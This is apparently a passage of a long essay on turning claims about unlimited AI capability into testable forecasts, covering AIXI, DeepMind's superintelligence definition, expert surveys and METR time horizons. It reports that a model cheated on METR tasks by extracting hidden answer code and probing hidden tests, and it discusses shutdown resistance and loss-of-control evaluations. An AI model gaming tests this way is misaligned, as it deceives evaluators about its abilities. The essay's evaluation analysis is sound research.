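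One remedy is to count only tasks that people care about. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that a strict restriction would invalidate many of the theory's guarantees. In any case, nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on approximating it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but conceded that building a practical test "is not straightforward".

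AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives simpler explanations more weight, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. It then chooses the action with the highest expected future reward across all these explanations. Arbital's *AIXI* says that a real AIXI could "tear apart a god like tinfoil", and compares AIXI to the perfect rolling sphere of physics lessons, which is unrealistic but necessary for understanding messier cases.

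AIXI performs best on average, but not in every environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Anyone who says yes gets the note, until the thirteenth, when he shoots anyone who says yes. An intelligent player will have learned to say yes by then and will be shot, while a less intelligent one may survive by luck.

### What an ideal machine can tell us about real ones

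Arguments about AI in the limit often move from what an ideal machine would do to what very capable real machines will do. The philosopher of science John Norton has shown how this kind of step can fail. In *Approximation and Idealization* (2012), he separates two meanings of "limit": the value that some property approaches along a series of objects, and the property of the object at the end of the series, if there is one. His examples are shapes that start as a sphere of radius 1.

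| How the sphere changes | Surface-to-volume ratio tends to | Limiting object | Its ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthens into a capsule, a cylinder with round ends | 2 | Infinite cylinder | 2 |
| Stretches in one direction into an ellipsoid | $3\pi/4\approx2.36$ | Infinite cylinder | 2 |
| Grows equally in all directions | 0 | None | None |

As the capsule gets longer, its surface-to-volume ratio approaches that of an infinite cylinder. The ellipsoid's ratio doesn't, because the ellipsoid tapers along its whole length however long it gets. If its radius is 1 and its half-length is $a$, its volume is $4\pi a/3$ and its surface area approaches $\pi^2a$, so the ratio approaches $3\pi/4$. The taper removes a third of the volume of a cylinder of the same length and radius, but only about a fifth of the curved surface. Using the infinite cylinder to estimate the ratio for very long ellipsoids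 therefore gives an answer about 15% too low, and stretching the ellipsoid further doesn't remove the error. The growing sphere has no limiting object, since every point of an infinite sphere would have to lie infinitely far from its centre.

AIXI, unlike a real system, is not part of the world it acts on, and making real systems more capable need not remove this difference. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating him. Nothing that happens in AIXI's environment can overwrite its way of choosing actions. AIXI might learn that a certain button ends its reward, but it has no way to represent that the button ends its own computation. The standard argument for resistance to shutdown requires an AI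 that knows it is a program with an off-switch. A real system runs on a computer inside the world and may well come to know this, so even one much weaker than AIXI is a better guide to shutdown resistance.

It is also a poor guide to rivalry between AIs. AIXI's hypotheses include only computable environments, and AIXI itself is not computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an environment containing a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses, so proofs that assume it is do not apply.

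Theorists have proposed several repairs to AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct one, "joint AIXI", which treats the agent's own actions as one more thing to predict. They prove that if an adversary picks the actions, joint AIXI's predictions can fail in an environment that only repeats each action back to it. But nobody knows whether the agent's own choices would ever form such a sequence, and a small adjustment to the probabilities lets joint AIXI learn any deterministic environment. Another version, reflective AIXI, can consider environments containing agents like itself, with help from a specially constructed oracle. These ideal agents behave differently, so "the limit of intelligence" does not refer to a single one.

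Even the original AIXI depends on its designer's choice of reference machine, the imaginary computer that runs the shortest programs, because Kolmogorov complexity is relative to that machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs a reference machine that gives high initial probability to an environment in which any departure from some chosen behaviour means zero reward for ever. AIXI then sticks to that behaviour unless it expects almost no reward from doing so, and it still counts as optimal even if the behaviour is to do nothing.

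The capsule and the ellipsoid approach the same infinite cylinder with different ratios. Similarly, to predict how AI systems will behave on the way to an endpoint, we would need to know the route as well as the endpoint. Genewein and colleagues describe algorithms that approximate AIXI more closely as computing power grows, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing resources for each equal gain. The report estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, but AI companies are mostly using it to pursue a different route.

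Limits can also combine properties that no single object could have. Norton's example in *Infinite Idealizations* (2012) is heat passing between two bodies. A smaller temperature difference wastes less but takes longer. Textbooks describe a perfect process in which heat passes with no temperature difference, which is impossible because no heat passes between bodies at the same temperature. An AI with literally unlimited computing power, running on a server that its owners can unplug, is a similar combination. A writer whose argument depends on the owners being able to unplug the server should assume a large but finite ability instead.

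AIXI is properly used as an upper bound, because no agent can have a higher average score, just as no chess player can play better than Shannon's exhaustive search. Forecasters need a level of capability below that bound, and most attempts to define one compare machines with people.

### DeepMind's comparison with experts from 2010

Earlier comparisons were vivid but hard to apply. One definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, but nobody has a way to measure either distance.

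Genewein and colleagues use AGI for a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and ASI for one that exceeds large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. Any definition by comparison with people has a problem, because people can do more as their tools improve. In the extreme case, humans could match an ASI at anything by building an ASI and giving it the task. Their report therefore limits the human experts to the technology of 2010. An ASI must at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of these experts, well coordinated and working on a single problem for ten years. It should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. With 20,000 experts and a tenfold speedup, that means beating 200,000 person-years of work in about a year.

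Nobody can run this comparison as described, because it would mean cutting a whole research field off from every invention since 2010. A tester could approximate it by training a model only on material from before 2010, giving it a problem that thousands of people worked on over the following decade, and checking whether it gets further in one year than they did in ten. This test would be harsh, because the experts gained new tools during the decade and a model trained on so much less material would be weaker than the system in question. A win on one problem would be impressive, but it wouldn't satisfy the definition, which covers virtually all problems.

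Mathematics has produced the most striking results so far. Genewein and colleagues' list of achievements includes AI-generated candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve a basic logic problem. Many theorists had built on the conjecture, but no group of tens of thousands had spent ten years trying to refute it, so even a valid refutation would not show that an AI would have beaten such a group.

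The definition sets a very high threshold for restating a limit claim. A yes answer would show that AI has the abilities that arguments for catastrophe assume, but would show nothing about its goals. A no answer would refute little, since an AI could do enormous damage while still being worse at archaeology than the world's archaeologists. A yes might also come too late to be useful, because a system that outperforms entire fields at virtually everything presumably also outperforms the field of computer security. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system that only matched experts across the board would arguably be a form of superintelligence. That lower level would be the better one to ask about if the forecast is meant as a warning.

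They also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, under which an AI is superintelligent once adding a large group of people makes virtually no difference to its performance. They reject it, partly because the bar could be much higher, since people working with a strong AI can do far more than people without one. The name also wrongly suggests that people would have no role left, when someone would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

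Yet the rejected definition is easier to test, because evaluators don't have to imagine a workforce from 2010. They can give the same tasks to the AI alone and to the AI with a team of experts, and compare the results. In chess, they could let grandmasters overrule a program's moves and see whether it wins more often. They would have to check that the experts really tried, because the two results would also match if the experts never overruled the AI.

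The report then lists limits that would apply to any ASI. Such a system could not send signals faster than light, erase information without spending energy, build every arrangement of matter that logic allows, or build anything instantly. Its measurements would be imprecise, which would limit prediction and control. Limits from the theory of computation would also apply, although problems that are intractable in the worst case often have good approximate solutions in practice. It could not settle questions that logicians have proved undecidable. If it could not simulate an experiment accurately enough, it would have to wait for the result.

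That last limit conflicts with the definition. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, no intelligence can finish it in six months. An ASI that must do virtually every task ten times faster therefore could not exist, unless the rules exempt tasks that consist mainly of waiting. The other limits are too loose to help a forecaster much. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell from the list whether an ASI could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate, and the speed of light would hardly constrain a hostile machine on Earth.

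### Agents whose mistakes nobody can predict

Yudkowsky's notion of efficiency resembles the definition that DeepMind's researchers rejected, since it also concerns whether people can still contribute anything. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines two kinds of efficiency, each relative to a particular observer and domain. An agent is epistemically efficient if the observer cannot predict the direction of its errors. It is instrumentally efficient if the observer cannot think of a strategy that would serve the agent's goals better than the one it chooses.

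An efficient agent can still be wrong. A superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but nobody should be able to tell in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high. If $\hat X$ is the agent's estimate of a quantity $X$, and $I$ is everything the observer knows, then

$$E[X-\hat X\mid I]=0$$

Share prices are an example of epistemic efficiency. They are often wrong, yet hardly anyone can repeatedly predict a 10% change in a large company's price over the next month. A chess program facing an ordinary player is an example of instrumental efficiency. If the program makes a strange move, the player should conclude that the move is better than it looks. Companies are not instrumentally efficient. A share price may jump when a company fires its chief executive, because many investors had known for years that the appointment was a mistake but had no way to profit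 from correcting it.

An efficiency claim is a claim that nobody can do a particular thing, so one person who does it refutes the claim, which is not true of limit claims. Suppose an AI estimates 1,000 unrelated quantities, choosing each number so that the truth is equally likely to lie above or below it, and a team of people calls "too high" or "too low" each time. Against an efficient AI, the team should be right about 500 times, and it has roughly a 1 in 12,000 chance of being right at least 560 times by luck. If 1,000 teams enter and all guess at random, at least one will more likely than not reach 550, so the evaluator has to test the winners again on new questions. Small biases take many more questions to find. An evaluator would need about 15,000 to detect reliably that people can call the direction 51% of the time.

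An unintelligent program can pass this test if the questions are badly chosen. A program that always predicts 500 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin is perfectly efficient despite having almost no knowledge. The test therefore needs questions on which skill improves the estimates. It also covers only the estimates an AI reports, and an AI with something to hide might report estimates it doesn't believe.

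Instrumental efficiency is harder to test because the evaluator must know the agent's goal and be able to try the alternative strategy. That is possible in games, simulations and some technical work. Kovarik and colleagues' premise that restrictions fail against a "sufficiently powerful" agent could become the claim that, for a given set of restrictions, an AI finds every workaround that human specialists can find. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI that found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, that could let a user gain forbidden privileges. That total would show efficiency only if human specialists searched the same code and found nothing that the AI had missed.

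Here the second of the three checks fails. If the specialists find a hundred flaws that the AI missed, the AI is not efficient, but an attacker needs only one flaw. A critic in the discussion below the Arbital entry argues that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting phenomena but necessary for almost none. The critic adds that the safety problem doesn't change in kind when a system becomes smarter than people in *every* way. The respondent concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs, but defends it as a quick answer to anyone who predicts that a very capable AI will do something obviously stupid.

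Another contributor tries to prove that any superintelligence is efficient. The contributor argues that it would correct any bias it knew of and is by definition better than people at predicting its own remaining errors, so people could never predict an error it had left uncorrected. But being better overall doesn't mean catching every error that someone else catches. A doctor who diagnoses more accurately than all her colleagues can still miss a case that one of them spots.

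A comparison with people suits the claim that AI could overpower humanity better than the claim that it would resist shutdown. Arbital distinguishes abilities with a relative threshold from those with an absolute one. The threshold for winning a conflict is relative because it depends on the opponent's abilities, whereas an AI could know that it runs on hardware with an off-switch regardless of how clever people are.

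### Why "all tasks" and "all occupations" drew different dates

A forecasting question that compares AI with people must also specify what the AI is to be better at. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, inadvertently showed how much the wording matters when it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the survey, which was conducted in October 2023.

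Some respondents forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when the same would be true of every occupation. Grace and colleagues told both groups to ignore jobs in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. They fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table gives the year in which the average curve reached 50%, along with the results of two earlier surveys.

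| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The order is the wrong way round. If occupations consist of tasks, then machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the second milestone cannot come later than the first. For any year $t$,

$$P(\text{all occupations by } t)\ \ge\ P(\text{all tasks by } t)$$

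The averages break this rule in all three surveys. No individual need have contradicted themselves, since the two questions went to different people.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason. The 2024 preprint discussed it under the heading "Framing effect", which the journal version changed to "Differences" because respondents may not have taken the questions to be about the same event. The questions also differed in two other ways. Only the first told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the second, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. That exercise seems the more likely cause, because it makes respondents think of the hardest case just before they are asked about all cases. A new survey could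 test this by asking about the hardest task before asking about all tasks.

In a third method, respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. Extrapolating from their answers gave a median of 19 more years, closer to the 24 for all tasks than to the 93 for all occupations. This is weak support for the earlier date, since progress may be unusually fast in the respondents' own areas.

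The wording of a question can change forecasts even when the event stays the same. Respondents who named the year by which "all tasks" would have a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years, such as 10 or 20 years ahead, implied 34 years. Questions about extinction have produced a far larger effect. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), people in a 2023 study gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw some everyday probabilities as examples, their median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

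The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), avoids some of these problems by asking a narrower question. In April and May 2026, panellists forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, under a definition limited to non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. Together these imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, so a headline that gives 2050 as the expected date makes AGI sound nearer than the experts think. The question specifies who decides whether AGI exists, but its meaning can change with the panel's opinions.

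Forecasts also depend on who is asked. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in an AI Futures Project survey about progress in 2025, the median date for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. That is 17 years earlier than the researchers' date for all tasks, though the wording also differs, since "cognitive" excludes physical work such as plumbing. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on that year's questions as people who expected it later, so the 2025 results could not show whose dates were better.

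## Task length as a measure of capability

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses a fixed list of tasks and times people doing them, whereas a survey question about "all tasks" leaves each respondent to imagine the tasks. An AI's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which METR predicts the AI will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, introduced the measure in March 2025. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

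Measuring tasks in hours is an appealing way to restate claims about the limits of AI capability because task length has no obvious ceiling, unlike a test score, which can't exceed 100%. An "arbitrarily capable" AI might therefore seem to be one that can complete tasks of any length.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives examples. The shortest tasks, such as recalling a point of syntax, take a programmer a few seconds. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip, takes about eight hours. Repairing the control algorithm of a four-wheeled robot whose wheels slip takes about 30 hours, and no task in the suite takes longer.

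METR first pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task is two hours long. If METR has no reliable human time for a task, it usually uses an expert's estimate, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

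Each AI then attempts every task about six times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's staff look for cheating and correct the marks. Finally, they fit a curve for the probability of success on a task of length $t$. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula that simplifies to

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

This is a logistic (S-shaped) curve when plotted against the logarithm of $t$. The probability is one half at $t=h$, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The constant $\beta$ sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, $h/4^{1/\beta}$.

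An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released in April 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file. These horizons imply that $\beta$ is about 0.8. The curve then predicts 91% success on one-hour tasks and 34% on 40-hour tasks, although METR has no tasks that long to check the 40-hour prediction.

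A horizon of 17 hours refers to tasks that take people 17 hours. When AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and the success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

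### How the horizon grew

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. Kwa and colleagues (2025) found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since then. In January 2026, METR revised the estimates using a larger set of tasks. This lowered the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161. The new estimate for the period since 2024 was 89 days. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 remained about 196 days, though METR had to use the old horizon estimates for models from before 2023.

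Most of the apparent acceleration in the post-2023 figure came from re-measuring the same models on new tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A forecaster who bet on the doubling time in 2025 would therefore have needed a rule for what happens when the tasks change.

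The table gives Metavert's figures for the last six models, with 95% confidence intervals for the 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | Interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 3.9 to 11.6 | 90 minutes |
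| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 3.1 to 12.8 | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 8.5 to 55.1 | 3.1 hours |

METR described the Mythos result as "at least 16 hours" and warned that its suite cannot reliably measure anything longer. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. The suite was close to saturation, the point at which models score too high for a test to distinguish between them. Saturation usually makes scores bunch together near the top, but here it makes the confidence interval much wider, because the model fails too few tasks for METR to estimate the task length at which it stops succeeding.

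In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The model's estimated time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR discards those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

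The cheating is better evidence for the argument about misspecified goals than any of the three horizons. A program's "pass" is an imperfect substitute for what METR wants, and a capable model got passes without doing the work.

METR's log of new time horizons ends with Mythos in May 2026, though companies have released stronger models since. METR has continued to evaluate models, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* concentrates on how much AI speeds up a developer's own research, whether the developer's agents could get away with serious harm, and what incidents inside the company reveal about the agents' goals. These questions matter more for safety than task length does, but answering them doesn't produce a single curve that a forecaster can extend.

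### Uncertainty in the measurements

METR's January revision increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. People had completed only 5 of the 31 under timed conditions, and METR used estimates for the other 26. *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that timed attempts in the original study ended after eight hours. This limit is probably one reason so few of the long tasks had timed completions. Longer attempts are also expensive. Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to make the time.

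METR's analysis suggests that about 80% of the task-length estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. These errors do not simply cancel out, because the tasks rated longest are more likely to have been overestimated, which makes models that solve them look more capable than they are. Correcting for this might lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, although METR is very unsure of that figure.

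Because there are so few long tasks, each one strongly affects the estimates. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6, then 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours. The estimate fell to 12 hours in March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve. Excluding publicly available tasks lowers it further, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

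A model's 50% horizon can also fall when the model gets better, so an improved model could drop below a threshold set in hours. METR showed this by recalculating the results for Opus 4.6 as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The real model's occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so the curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

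Some doublings of the time horizon also require a larger gain in capability than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the data without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason why the relation between time and difficulty should stay linear beyond 30 hours. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so none can definitively show how much better one system is than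 another.

### Why the success rate matters

People who delegate work usually want it to succeed more than half the time. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because failures have serious consequences or are hard to detect. The choice of success rate can also change which model ranks higher. Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini has the longer 80% horizon.

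The fitted curve for Mythos implies a 98% horizon of about eight minutes and a 99% horizon of about three and a half minutes. METR does not publish such figures. Measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, no model could reach 99%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve, which assumes that an AI has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Its probability of success is then $2^{-t/h}$, where $t$ is the length of the task and $h$ is the AI's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Mythos's half-life of 17.4 hours gives an 80% horizon of 5.6 hours and a 99% horizon of 15 minutes, both well above what METR's curve implies.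 Later analyses found that the risk of failure seems to fall as a task goes on, and in 2026 Ord dropped the assumption of a constant rate.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that these data cannot show how the risk changes within a task. Suppose an AI never fails on half of its tasks and has a high, constant risk of failure per minute on the other half. It mostly succeeds at very short tasks of both kinds, but as tasks get longer, its success rate drops towards 50% and levels off. This looks like a falling risk, even though the risk is constant within every task. Researchers need to run the same tasks repeatedly to distinguish this case from one where the risk does fall within a task. The difference matters for predictions about long projects, because if the risk does fall, an AI that gets through the first week of a month-long project without failing will probably finish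 it.

Estimates of the 80% horizon depend heavily on modelling. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed the data and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at about 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but only 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random. These estimates differ because some tasks are far harder than others of the same length. METR's own figure was about 15 minutes. A statistician who works with METR agreed that a randomly picked task is the right case to consider, but his own model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had treated errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty, but settling the dispute would require more human timings.

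Another possibility is to use human reliability as the standard, since people also fail at long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task at which an AI is more reliable than METR's human professionals. By this measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. For Claude Opus 4.5, it came to 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, though the author told readers not to take that figure literally. According to *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the same model's horizon would be 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks as METR's professionals did. When the human and AI reliability curves are nearly parallel, a small change in either one greatly shifts the point where they cross, which is the horizon.

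### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon AI would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. The longest horizon measured by then was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and her forecast was higher because recent progress might have been faster than that trend.

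She withdrew the forecast the following month in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, explaining that Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. She did not take that number literally, but the model had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. AI agents had also written an imperfect web browser and compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. She no longer thought it plausible that AI would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months. Her new guess was more than 100 hours, which would require three doublings in ten months, or one about every 100 days.

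The forecast had a number, a date and a range, so new evidence could count against it within weeks. The release of Opus 4.6 did not count against any claim about what "sufficiently advanced" AI could do. Cotra also raised her probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. She had put it at 10% in January, then came to think that was a bit high after hearing from other forecasters, but now 10% seemed right again.

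But whether the original forecast failed depends on how it is resolved. By early December 2026, the highest horizon METR had published without disowning it was still the 17.4 hours for Mythos. If the question used the highest such figure, the answer would fall within Cotra's first range and far below her second guess. A question about the true horizon could not be resolved, because nobody has the tasks to measure it. The forecast she withdrew may score better than its replacement simply because METR ran out of long tasks. Cotra had warned in February that her colleagues might struggle to create tasks that could measure AI through the end of the year.

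A question writer could have planned for this by making the question void if fewer than, say, 20 tasks exceed the threshold, and by counting cheating as failure. A forecaster would then give one probability that the measurement will exist and another for its value if it does.

### Extrapolating to 10,000 experts for ten years

The trend looks as if it could give a date for superintelligence. DeepMind's definition requires a system that outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for a decade. At 2,000 working hours a year, 10,000 experts would put in 200 million hours. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, the number of doublings needed is

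$$\log_2\frac{200{,}000{,}000}{16}\approx 23.6$$

The table gives the time this would take from spring 2026, along with some nearer targets.

| Target | Hours of work | Doublings | At 131 days each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person for a month | 167 | 3.4 | 1.2 years | 2.0 years |
| One person for a year | 2,000 | 7.0 | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| One person for ten years | 20,000 | 10.3 | 3.7 years | 6.0 years |
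| 10,000 people for ten years | 200,000,000 | 23.6 | 8.5 years | 13.8 years |

On these figures, AI would reach the last target in late 2034 or early 2040. METR rounds 196 days up to seven months, and using the unrounded figure would move the later date about a year earlier.

The forecast depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time gives forecasts from 6.9 to 10.4 years. The confidence interval for Mythos, from 8.5 to 55 hours, spans only 2.7 doublings, or about a year at the faster rate. Using the 80% horizon instead of the 50% one would add about ten months.

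The projected dates depend most on whether growth stays exponential. In the statistical reanalysis that disputed METR's 80% horizon, four trend shapes fitted the data about equally well. The average date for a 125-year horizon was July 2032 with steady doubling and December 2029 with steadily accelerating growth. With growth that levels off, AI almost never reached even a one-month horizon. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's 2025 paper, replied that data going back to 2019 would probably favour steady doubling or slight acceleration. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the trend to a horizon of one working year and presents its dates as what follows if the trend continues, not as a forecast.

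The first of the deeper problems with this calculation is that 200 million hours of work by 10,000 people is not a single 200-million-hour task. METR's tasks are meant to be coherent pieces of work that nobody can easily split up. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so such a batch would not lengthen any model's horizon. A research programme lies somewhere between such a batch and a single long task.

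Cotra argues that longer tasks are easier to divide among people. Several people cannot usefully work together on fixing one small bug, but a month-long project splits fairly well into parts, and a project of several years should nearly always be split. Taken alone, this would imply that an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the work. She doubts that this would fully work, because people on a long project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

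One of her colleagues at METR therefore proposed measuring a task by the calendar time that a large team would need. On METR's existing tasks this is about the same as the time one person needs, so the starting point is still 16 hours. But the experts' decade then counts as only 20,000 working hours, which is 10.3 doublings away instead of 23.6, and the estimate at the faster rate falls from 8.5 years to 3.7. Changing the definition of "length" therefore moves the date by almost five years, more than it moves across METR's whole confidence interval for the doubling time. The new estimate also assumes that the trend measured on tasks for one person holds for tasks that need a team.

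A second problem is that METR's tasks are mostly clean software work. They come with clear instructions, need little background knowledge, and have answers that a program can check. METR compares its contractors to new hires, who take longer than someone familiar with the code. AI does worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, a lag of about two years at 131 days per doubling. METR put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. A horizon is meaningless in areas where the time a task takes people hardly predicts whether AI will succeed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excluded such cases, and Nguyen and Fithian mention video understanding as an example. DeepMind's definition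 covers virtually all cognitive tasks, so the date AI meets it would depend on the slowest areas.

Third, the measure may stop working before it reaches the target. Suppose an AI succeeds at 60% of even the longest tasks that people can do. Its success rate never falls to 50%, so its 50% horizon is infinite. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* discusses the argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon for this reason, since it could do any task that people can. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth in the horizon would have to speed up at some point. METR considers this a good argument but says that there is little data on how fast the speed-up would be, and that changing this assumption alone can move a forecasting model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

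An AI has an infinite horizon if its success rate never falls below the chosen rate, however long the task. This could be true of a system no better than a good human team, so an infinite horizon does not imply unlimited capability. Under the definition that compares AI with people, the horizon becomes infinite as soon as AI is even slightly more reliable than people at every task length. Two systems could both have infinite horizons even if one was far more capable. Hours therefore cannot rank systems in the range that claims about unlimited capability concern, and the target of 200 million hours may not mark a separate stage.

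### Which horizon a risk argument needs

METR has used horizons to argue that a model was too weak to be dangerous. In November 2025 it judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was unlikely to automate AI research or to copy itself and survive outside human control, partly because its 50% horizon was between 75 and 350 minutes. This is a sound use of the measure, because a model that cannot finish a day's work alone is unlikely to be able to run a research laboratory. But the argument needs an upper limit on the horizon, and METR cannot set one when it has no tasks long enough to test the model. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research, but it had to rely on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

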